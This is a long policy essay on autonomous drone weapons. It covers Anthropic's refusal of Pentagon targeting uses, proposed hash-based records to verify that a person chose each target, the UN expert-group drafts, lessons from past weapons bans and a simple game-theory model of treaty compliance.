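By refusing, Anthropic withheld a product the Pentagon valued. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and until recently Anthropic was the only AI supplier approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web. Replacing Claude took months of work. But the Pentagon has since signed classified deals with OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so the refusal delayed some uses of AI more than it prevented them.

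A search-and-strike drone doesn't need Claude. Large language models run on powerful servers, while a drone's recognition software can run on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Much of the underlying technology is free. The American researcher Joseph Redmon helped create YOLO, a fast program for recognising objects in images, and published its code for anyone to use. In February 2020 he said he had stopped doing this kind of research because he could no longer ignore its military applications. Other researchers released an improved version about two months later, and developers have produced many more since.

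A refusal might still influence what other companies and officials consider acceptable. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former judges, retired officers and technology trade groups, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Many of these supporters may have cared more about how the government treated a contractor than about autonomous weapons. The punishment may also influence companies, since any supplier can now see what might happen if it refuses publicly.

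A company's ban may be most useful for assigning responsibility. If a company has said publicly that its system isn't reliable enough to select targets, an officer who uses it that way will find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen a mistake. This narrows the responsibility gap, but only for that company's product.

A supplier would also struggle to enforce a restriction that the military had accepted. Anthropic can't see the requests that Pentagon staff send to Claude, so if a unit broke the contract by using Claude to select targets, the company would probably find out only if somebody told it.

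## Can anyone check who or what chose the target?

A software company often can't see how a military customer uses its product, and a government knows even less about a rival's drones. If two rivals joined a treaty that required a person to select every target, each would want to check whether the other was complying. Arms control specialists call this checking verification. The most detailed plan for verifying limits on autonomous weapons comes from the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who belong to a group of scientists that campaigns for a ban.

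### Why inspectors can't just look

Inspectors have told near-identical weapons apart before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off.

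A drone that selects its own targets may be physically identical to one that needs an operator's approval. Suppose two drones have the same camera, radio, warhead and computer, and both run software that finds and marks vehicles. One waits for its operator to approve a target and the other strikes without waiting. The difference may be a single value in a settings file. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting a weapon of this kind to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

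Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armies would almost certainly refuse, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could work out how to disguise one. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that code can be very hard to follow even when it is well documented, and an army might obscure it deliberately. The recognition software is harder still to follow, since it is a neural network, made up largely of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Fujimoto and Benz think that methods for interpreting such networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. But inspectors would mainly need to know what happens between the software recognising a target and the drone striking it, and a more ordinary part of the program usually controls that.

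Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date, because an army could upload different software as soon as the inspectors left (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). This is the problem of latent capability, an ability that a weapon has but doesn't use. The owner of a drone that proposes targets may sincerely intend to keep the human approval step, then remove it during a war. Altmann concludes that nobody can realistically confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously.

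Gubrud observes that if a weapon has neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator, one can reasonably infer that its makers intend it to operate autonomously. Russia's later V2Us, which had no modem, would fit that description. But a drone with a radio may also be intended to operate autonomously, because having a radio doesn't mean that anyone has to use it.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check. Bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings are visible from outside, so inspectors could confirm that a drone had none. Altmann would prefer such a ban but accepts that it is too late, since around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024. Small drones have made such a ban even harder, because a soldier can fix a grenade to a shop-bought quadcopter in minutes.

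### Checking the attack instead of the drone

Gubrud and Altmann would therefore check each attack after it happens. Under the treaty they propose, an accountable person would have to select every target and order every strike by a remotely operated weapon, and the army would have to keep a record of that person doing both. An international treaty body would hold just enough information to tell whether anyone had altered the record.

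Their plan relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the code is always 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same code, changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. An army could hand over the code soon after an attack and keep the video secret. If it later released the video, the treaty body could recalculate the code to check whether the file had changed.

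### One strike, sealed and opened

Imagine a quadcopter that drops a small bomb and flies home. Its operator sees a truck on a farm track, marks it at 14:06:02 and orders the drop at 14:06:09. The drone releases the bomb two seconds later.

The operator and the responsible commander each carry a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon won't work without both keys. A black box in the control console saves everything from 14:05:30 to 14:06:15, including the video the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and both identity codes. Another black box on the drone saves the drone's data.

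Next to each black box is a "glass box", whose hardware and software anyone can examine. The console's glass box stores the time of the order and the fingerprint of the console's record, and immediately sends both to the drone's glass box. The drone's glass box stores them with the time of the bomb's release and a fingerprint of the drone's data.

| What the boxes record | Who holds it | When the treaty body sees it |
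|---|---|---|
| Both videos, the commands and the identity codes | The state that made the attack | Only if it asks about this strike |
| The drone's own data | The state that made the attack | Only if it asks about this strike |
| Fingerprints and times | The glass boxes, then the treaty body | At the next inspection or secure download |

Some weeks later, inspectors visit the base, check that the glass boxes are working and properly installed, and download the codes. They learn that an order to attack came from this console at 14:06:09, but not where the attack was or what the bomb hit.

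Suppose the truck's owner complains that it was carrying potatoes and that no person chose to attack it. The treaty body asks the state for the record. The state can withhold it until it no longer matters to the fighting, which Altmann expects to take months but probably not much longer than a year. When the files arrive, the treaty body recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with those it already has. It checks that the order came before the release, and that the console's code is in the drone's glass box, which shows that the console and the drone were in contact. Its staff can then watch what the operator saw and did in the seven seconds between marking the truck and ordering the drop.

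Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the fingerprints, but the times would show when and how often each console was used to attack, which an enemy would probably like to know. The treaty body would also see some secrets during a challenge, such as the quality of the drone's camera. The state could reveal less by sealing each part of the record separately and releasing the video of the operator's hands without the camera feed. Without the feed, though, the treaty body could not judge whether the operator had seen enough to make a real choice.

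### What the sealed record would miss

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file since the console sealed it, but not that the events in the file were genuine. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An army could let software pick the truck and have a soldier tap the screen for the camera. But if the drone really waited for the tap, the soldier could have refused, so the fraud would restore some of the human control it was meant to avoid.

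The record would be more useful for detecting approval given without real judgment, because it would show how long the operator looked at the picture and how much the picture revealed. Gubrud and Altmann want a strict standard, under which the commander must be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's own recognition of the target. If an operator approved every marked vehicle within a second, the records would show each failure to meet that standard.

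The biggest gap is attacks that have no record. Random checks work well on records that exist. If 1% of a state's recorded attacks lacked a proper human command, and the treaty body examined 300 at random, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a state that wanted to cheat would use drones without glass boxes. The whole system is therefore only as strong as its weakest check, because a careful cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check one another's large AI systems, makes this point about cheating in general.

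To find unrecorded attacks, the treaty body would have to start with attacks observed on the battlefield and ask the state for the matching records. Altmann suggests some grounds for suspicion, such as a drone reacting faster than a person could, or a swarm splitting into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control. He also suggests collecting witness statements and searching the internet. The state could reply that the drone wasn't its own, or produce the record of a different strike nearby. On a front where both sides make thousands of attacks, the treaty body might not be able to show that either answer was false.

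When a drone destroys itself in an attack, it also destroys the glass box on board. Altmann would have such a drone send its data to the console just before the attack, and compute both fingerprints there. The weapon would then no longer provide independent evidence. For a lock-on drone, the record could still show the pilot clicking on a vehicle before the link failed, but it couldn't show whether the drone then drifted to another one. Altmann lists the rules for self-destroying weapons, which include most small attack drones in Ukraine, among the parts that researchers still have to work out.

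Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, which seems right for storage. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone attacks a day and keeps about 45 megabytes of video for each. A year of video would take up roughly 165 terabytes, or about ten large hard disks. The fingerprints and times would take up less space than a single film. But a tamper-resistant box would add relatively little to the price of a large reusable drone and proportionally much more to the price of one as cheap as the Molniya. The scheme would also require every armed drone to be registered and open to inspection, a huge task for a country that builds as many as Ukraine does.

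*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes software that ties a registered autonomous weapon to its rules of engagement, its commander's intent and its mission plan. If a drone is out of contact when it attacks, some checks run only when the link returns, and the system records each result against the officer who approved the plan. A drone that destroys itself while out of contact would never deliver those later results. The record would identify someone to answer for the attack, but that officer would have approved a plan rather than a target. The system would therefore suit a treaty that allowed search-and-strike drones within set limits better than one that required a person to select each target.

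### Declarations, limits, tests and wreckage

States could also tell one another what drones they have. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European agreements on military openness, governments exchange photographs of their main weapon types and details such as the weight of a tank and the calibre of its gun. Altmann would add the size of remotely controlled weapons. A declaration gives inspectors a list to check against, though it doesn't reveal how a drone's software works. If an undeclared type turned up at the front, the state that owned it would have to explain why it hadn't been declared.

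A treaty could limit things that inspectors can measure, such as the range, flight time or number of drones. A drone that can stay in the air for only 20 minutes can't search a whole province, whoever selects its targets. But the same limit would restrict piloted drones, and armies would resist giving those up. Large aircraft are easy to count because they need runways and hangars, but small drones that workshops assemble from commercial parts are very hard to count.

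The radio link might be a better feature to regulate. If a treaty required every armed drone to carry a working link to an operator, inspectors could check for one in a depot and investigators could check for one in a wreck. An army could comply and still let its drones attack without using the link, so the rule would catch only drones that lack a working link, including the later V2Us.

Observers could watch drones at military exercises. If a drone attacked without approval, they would have good evidence that it could, but if it waited, they would know only that it waited that day. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test ended. A drone wouldn't even need to detect the observers, because a technician could change the setting before they arrived.

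Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing in autonomous mode, which would be difficult to conceal on a large scale. Events have partly supported them, since Ukrainians noticed Russia's V2U drone within months of its first known use. But Russia didn't need to conceal a large test programme at home, because it could try the drones out in an ongoing war.

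Wreckage is the only one of these sources that doesn't depend on the suspected state's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, draws on drone forensics to argue for checking after the event whether states are violating restrictions. The findings from Zaporizhzhia published in August 2026 show how much investigators can learn from a wreck when its owner hasn't encrypted the data. An army that expected this could encrypt the data or have the computer erase itself. Investigators might still see that a drone had no antenna, but if it had one, they might never learn whether anyone had used it. They would also need access to the wreck, which usually means that one of the warring parties collects the evidence against the other. A treaty that made glass boxes compulsory would help, because a wreck without one would itself be a violation.

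### What research on AI treaties adds

Since 2025 several research groups have studied how governments could verify agreements about AI in general. Most of this work concerns the largest models, which need enormous computing power. The United Nations' short brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, for example by controlling the movement of AI hardware. Governments can look for large data centres much as they look for missile silos.

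That approach doesn't work well for a drone whose recognition software runs on a civilian computer costing a few hundred dollars. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, in its discussion of military limits, that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. A report presented by IAPS, an AI policy research institute, describes a scheme that would need both special verification hardware inside data centres and a new data centre that each side had verified. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* also concludes that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces "severe political challenges". Drones are harder to inspect than data centres, which stay in one place and can be opened to inspectors by their owners, because drones are used at the front against an enemy who wants to learn how they work.

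Some of the research does apply. If a large model in a data centre chose targets for drones that stayed connected, checks on that data centre might help show how the army was using the model. Whistleblower protection could work for almost any rule. A soldier ordered to switch off the approval step would know about it, and so would the technician who wrote the update. Gubrud and Altmann had already proposed in 2013 that national laws require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them.

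The need for secrecy limits all of these methods. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that each additional check may expose strategically valuable information, while hiding that information leaves doubts about compliance. Better AI analysis could make this worse by letting inspectors infer more from whatever they saw. The sealed record is meant to avoid this trade-off by delaying disclosure and limiting it to a few attacks. This works fairly well for the camera feed, which loses much of its value within a year, but less well for the drone's design, which the army may still be using.

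### What the UN drafts contain

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS) includes none of these checks between states. It relies instead on measures that each government would apply to itself. Under the draft, states should review whether a new autonomous weapon would be lawful, test it, including in realistic simulations, and review it again after major changes to how it selects targets. They must also have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have been unlawful.

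These measures could prevent mistakes, since a good test might reveal before launch that a drone confuses ambulances with troop carriers. But only the government that ran the test would have to know the result. The quality of the reviews probably also varies a great deal. According to a United Nations transcript from the experts' final week, Ukraine's delegate said some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective review procedures, while some of its members have none.

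The draft comes closest to openness in a sentence that encourages states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain's delegate thought this sentence gave the paragraph its particular value, because such exchanges could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. They might do so among allies, but an army can describe an excellent review procedure without disclosing what it concluded about any particular drone.

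Some delegates were open to going slightly further. Peru could have accepted dropping the word "internal" from the passage on investigations, and Ukraine said the duty to investigate was not exclusively a domestic matter. The chair's revised draft, presented on 3 September, moved in the opposite direction. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that what appears to be the same paragraph now contained only the essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

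Human Rights Watch noted that the final report also lost its reference to traceability. In technical use, traceability means being able to reconstruct how an AI system reached its output and what data went into it. That would help an army find out why its drone had attacked a particular van, but wouldn't oblige the army to tell anyone. The British delegate explained that the word doesn't generally mean that outsiders could trace an attack back to a person.

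Shortly before the report was adopted on 4 September, Turkey said in a statement recorded by the United Nations that nobody should take the report as an obligation to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. It added that the report shouldn't affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities. Turkey exports armed drones, so it has a commercial reason as well as a military one to protect their software. Its statement doesn't rule out a sealed record, which doesn't require sharing the drone's source code or training data. Only the glass box has to be open, and its software has nothing to do with recognising targets.

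Inspections are unlikely to be added in the next two years. Any such clause would need consensus, and at the November conference Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

### Whether to agree a ban that nobody can fully check

Many governments hold that they should not give up a weapon unless they can confirm that their enemies have done the same. Altmann largely agrees. If one side secretly keeps a banned weapon, it could defeat a more honest rival, and fear of this gives even the honest side a reason to keep some. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, wrote that arms control of AI-enabled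 weapons is "currently technically unverifiable", although it recommended research to change that. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used alleged verification problems as a pretext for opposing arms control.

States have nonetheless made many arms control agreements with little or no checking. Gubrud and Altmann write that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect and on blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements operate without any oversight. That figure doesn't measure how often states comply, and the Uppsala researchers consider such arrangements fragile. CNAS (2022) notes that states sometimes also limit themselves through tacit understandings, though it describes arms control as the exception and competition as the rule.

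How much checking a ban needs depends partly on how much a country could gain by secretly violating it. A few hidden nuclear warheads could decide a war, so inspectors have to look for small violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a permanent inspectorate. Small drones matter mainly in large numbers. A unit that secretly sent out ten search-and-strike drones might never be caught, but it wouldn't win the war. An army that used them every day for months would leave wrecks and witnesses, and some of its soldiers would probably talk. Violations of a ban on *use* would therefore tend to become visible at about the point when they became militarily important.

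This reasoning doesn't cover a surprise attack. A state could require human approval for its drones' targets through years of exercises, then remove that requirement from all of them the night before an invasion. Inspecting the records months later wouldn't help the defender. But the defender would probably also have drones that propose targets, and could make the same change within days. This ability to switch quickly makes a ban easier to abandon but also less dangerous to join, because a state that keeps its promise isn't left far behind one that breaks it.

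A ban on *possessing* drones that can select their own targets is much harder to defend on these grounds. Nobody could check it without the kind of software inspection that armies reject, and even that would be out of date after the next update. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes verification a condition for prohibiting particular military uses of AI, along with clarity among states about which uses they have banned. A ban on possession meets neither condition, but a rule that a person must select each target can come reasonably close to meeting both, provided that armies keep records and investigators can reach the wrecks.

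Altmann suggests that states could start keeping such records voluntarily, without waiting for a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the fingerprints and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. Armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, so they would mainly have to add the glass boxes and the hashing software. A government falsely accused of letting a drone choose its own target could then produce evidence that a person had chosen it.

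## Which earlier weapons bans held, and what makes a government keep one?

Few weapons bans have had inspectors, yet some have kept a usable weapon out of war for decades, while others collapsed within weeks of war breaking out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare attempted bans from the ancient Hindu Laws of Manu, which forbade poisoned arrows, to this century's treaties. They call a ban successful if it changes what states do, even if a few states break it.

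The six cases below all concern weapons that engineers could already build or soon would.

| Ban | What it forbade | Military value | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons, for five years | Unknown at the time | By looking up | It lapsed, and bombing from the air became normal |
| Submarines, 1936 | Sinking merchant ships before the people aboard were safe | Very high | Survivors' accounts | It failed within weeks of war |
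| Poison gas, 1925 and 1993 | Use, and later possession too | Low against troops with masks | Victims' symptoms, and later inspectors | It has mostly held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Making and keeping them | Doubtful | No inspectors | It has mostly held, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently | Modest | No inspectors | It has held |
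| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Use, production, storage and transfer | Considerable on a long land border | Members' own reports and outside researchers | Most members keep it, but five have left |

### Balloons and submarines

Delegates at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899 worried that armies would use balloons to bombard cities far behind the front, so they banned bombardment from balloons for five years. When states renewed the ban in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not join, though they accepted a separate rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means".

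A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, killing nine civilians. German air raids later killed about 1,400 people in Britain. The rule against bombing undefended towns protected few cities, because almost all of them had some defences. Germany used Warsaw's defences as its excuse for bombing the city in 1939, just after agreeing to President Franklin Roosevelt's request that all sides spare civilians.

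Germany and Britain avoided deliberately bombing each other's cities for almost a year, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to fear of retaliation rather than respect for the law. During that time, both moved from bombing ships to bombing military targets on land, often so inaccurately that civilians died. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and soon both air forces were attacking cities on purpose. Because the rules allowed some bombing, no single step in this escalation clearly broke them.

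The 1936 London Protocol held submarines to the same rule as surface warships, which had to get everyone off a merchant ship before sinking it. But a submarine had no room for survivors, and it lost its only real advantage when it surfaced to give a warning. This problem had already appeared in the First World War. German submarines mostly followed the rules at first, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania without warning, killing more than 1,000 people.

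On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow the protocol. He relaxed the order within weeks, as British merchant ships were carrying guns again and could report submarines' positions by radio. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but they did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the Americans had fought the same way.

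### Gas and disease

The first modern ban on poison gas, in 1899, covered only gas delivered by projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that a canister is not a projectile. Its enemies soon used gas too, and by the end of the First World War both sides had fired a total of 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. It injured soldiers horribly but had little effect on the outcome of the war, since troops with protective gear usually survived it.

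The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war but provided no inspectors. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but almost never used gas on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth think this was because both sides expected gas to bring retaliation without winning the war. The rule was also easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous".

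Fear of retaliation did not protect people who couldn't retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Bashar al-Assad's government used it against Syrian civilians. Assad's government did so even after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans possession as well as use and has permanent inspectors. Even so, the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, by 2023.

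The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making and keeping germ weapons. Armies gave up fairly little, because diseases act slowly and can spread back to the attacker's own troops. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets were building a large secret programme when they joined, and kept it going into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

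Fujimoto and Benz see a parallel with military AI, which they expect to be even harder to verify. The Soviet case supports them, since the Soviet Union secretly developed weapons in breach of the treaty. More encouragingly, it is not known to have attacked anyone with them. A ban on drones that select their own targets could fail in the same limited way, with armies secretly keeping the software but not using it.

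### Lasers that blind

In the early 1990s, governments feared that armies would soon be able to blind soldiers permanently with lasers. In 1995 they banned lasers "specifically designed" to do so, before any army depended on them. No army is known to have adopted such a weapon since, although many could build one.

The reasoning behind the ban on blinding lasers is odd, because the law allows a soldier to kill an enemy but not to blind him with a laser. The ban probably held because armies gave up little by accepting it. They may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which can put an enemy out of action for as long as they need.

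Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on new weapons work better when they refer to a weapon's purpose than when they list technical details, which soon become outdated. The UN expert group instead defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, because an army could easily claim to have designed a weapon for another purpose. The ban on blinding lasers could probably use the word "designed" more safely, because few armies badly wanted to evade it.

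### Landmines

Of the six weapons, the anti-personnel mine most closely resembles a self-selecting drone, because the person who lays it doesn't choose who will step on it. States first tried to regulate mines through a 1980 protocol that restricted their use near towns and set conditions such as marking minefields, but many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

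In 1995 only 14 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines at the UN talks. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty outside those talks, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Its members must destroy their stocks of mines within four years and may not attach reservations. The treaty has no inspection system, but members have to report on their stocks. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines also publishes research every year in Landmine Monitor.

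*The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. But millions of mines remain in national stockpiles, according to *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (Global Issues, 2026).

Casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose again. In 2025 mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, or 19 a day. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) partly blames new use, production and acquisition of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. The two countries account for half of the world total, and neither has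 joined the treaty.

The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members on 1 December 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). By 20 February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left. Russia had never joined. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study from Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), traces Finland's decision mainly to what the Finns learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine, and partly to changes in American and Finnish politics. Finland now plans to acquire a million mines (Overton 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*).

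Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty so easily, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit, and Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine uses mines.

These are serious losses, but the treaty still has 162 members. Landmine Monitor's latest report found new use of landmines by five governments: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine is a member. Apart from Ukraine, the members that changed their minds withdrew openly instead of cheating.

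### How self-selecting drones score

Scharre and Lamberth distinguish between conditions that make a ban desirable and conditions that make it feasible. A ban is desirable to governments if the weapon seems more horrible than useful. It is feasible if, among other things, the rule is clear and armies can comply with it in practice. They consider military value the most important condition. They find that a ban's legal status makes little or no difference, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings.

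The table scores two possible rules for drones on these conditions. The first would require a person to select every target, and the second would only forbid drones from selecting people as targets. "Good" means the condition favours a ban. The scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by a step.

| Condition | A person selects every target | Drones may not select people |
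|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Poor | Mixed |
| Perceived horror | Mixed | Good |
| Clarity | Mixed | Mixed |
| Ability to comply | Mixed | Mixed |

Military value is the main obstacle to a ban, because self-selecting drones can withstand jamming and save pilots. It is less clear how much they add beyond terminal guidance, but that uncertainty doesn't help a ban. Germany tried gas in 1914 and 1915 partly because nobody yet knew it would fail to decide the war.

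Gas and blinding lasers provoke *horror* because people find the injuries they cause especially cruel. A drone's warhead causes the same wounds whether a person or the drone selected the target, so people object instead to how the target was selected. Surveys suggest that this objection weakens if people think the drone is accurate. The objection is probably strongest when drones hunt individual people.

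On *clarity*, "a person selects every target" is nearly as simple as "no gas", but the rule needs a definition of selection, which diplomats have argued about for years. The rule could still hold, since the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions also combine a simple ban with complicated definitions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bomblets, but exempts some that release fewer than ten. One condition is that each bomblet must be "designed to detect and engage a single target object". The drafters thus treated a limited kind of automatic targeting as a safeguard for civilians.

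The narrower rule could be widened step by step, as happened with the bombing of cities. If an army may let drones hunt tanks but not people, a commander under pressure might add trucks to the target profile, then vans, then anything that moves. The mine treaty avoids much of this problem because the anti-personnel mines it bans are physically different from the anti-vehicle mines it does not ban. A drone that hunts tanks, by contrast, may need only new software to hunt soldiers.

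A ban on letting drones select their own targets looks easier to comply with than the rule for submarines was. A submarine crew that obeyed the rule gave up the submarine's main advantage. A drone unit barred from letting software choose targets could still use lock-on drones, fibre-optic drones, and artillery. But it would have to call off some attacks when the link to the operator failed, and its commanders would see each of these as a missed chance.

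Scharre and Lamberth list further conditions that affect both rules equally. A ban is easier if few states need to agree, but dozens of countries have armed drones and almost any workshop can build one. It is also easier if states can see one another's violations, but a drone strike rarely shows whether a person or the drone chose the target. Fear of reprisal is more promising, because two states with armed drones could each answer a violation in kind within days.

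These conditions explain past bans better than they predict new ones, because they are drawn from a small number of cases that historians judge with hindsight. A weapon that armies didn't use can look less useful than it was. Scharre and Lamberth themselves point out that gas has some value even against a prepared enemy, because soldiers fight badly in masks.

### A game between two rivals

A simple model shows why two rival states might break a ban they both want, and how detection changes that. Each state decides whether to deploy drones that select their own targets. The first number in each cell is state A's result. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

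| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to mutual deployment (1 each). But if B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back, and if B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by deploying whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both deploy and each gets 1.

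Now suppose that a state that deploys alone loses 5 if others detect it, perhaps through sanctions or lost allies. If the chance of detection is *p*, deploying alone is worth 4 − 5*p* on average. Holding back is worth 3, so it is the better choice when *p* is more than 0.2. At a detection rate of 50%, a state that deploys alone gets 1.5 on average instead of 3. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation if the penalty is large and someone imposes it.

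Mutual restraint is then stable, but mutual deployment may be stable too. If nobody punishes a state for deploying when its rival has also deployed, the state still gets 0 for holding back alone and gets 1 for deploying. In that case the model has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

A needs less trust in B when detection is more likely. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. A's average payoff is 3*q* if it holds back and *q*(4 − 5*p*) + (1 − *q*) if it deploys. Holding back is therefore better when *p* times *q* is more than 0.2. With a 50% chance of detection, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to do the same. With a 25% chance, that figure rises to 80%.

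False accusations make restraint harder. Suppose investigators wrongly blame a restrained state with probability *f*, and it suffers the same penalty as a cheat. Holding back against a restrained rival is then worth only 3 − 5*f*, so the chance of catching a real cheat must exceed the chance of a false accusation by more than 0.2. Investigators could make this mistake with drones, because a lock-on drone that drifts onto the wrong vehicle can look like one that chose that target itself. An accident can end restraint that both sides wanted, as when bombers hit London by mistake in 1940.

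The penalty can also come from the rival. Suppose the states play the same game every year, see every violation, and never trust each other again after the first. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It comes out ahead only if it cares less than a third as much about each year as about the one before. The threat of such a penalty may best explain why gas stayed in storage in the Second World War, when neither side expected a court to punish anyone for using it.

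### War and rival programmes

If a country at war believes that being the only one to deploy could save it from defeat, the benefit might be 6 instead of 4, which raises the chance of detection needed to deter it from 0.2 to 0.6. If the benefit is 8 or more, even certain detection isn't enough. Penalties also have less effect on a government that has little left to lose. Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so a few more for using self-selecting drones would probably not deter it.

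The five states that left the mine treaty faced a rival, Russia, that was already using mines, so they were not tempted to cheat one that was holding back. In the model, a state whose rival has deployed does better by deploying too. Better inspections would hardly have changed Finland's decision, since Russia's use of mines was already known.

Rumours of a weapon, like real weapons, can encourage a government to develop its own. Before the attack at Ypres, American newspapers carried false reports of a French artillery shell that released poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth think these reports may have encouraged Germany to develop its own gas weapons. Drone makers' exaggerated claims of autonomy could give a rival's generals a similar argument for catching up, though Russia's V2U probably gives them a stronger one already.

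On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no law.

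The command's name can mislead, because its mission as the memo describes it doesn't require drones to choose their own targets. The mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, which would include drones whose pilots choose every target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would apply to the command as it does to the rest of the department.

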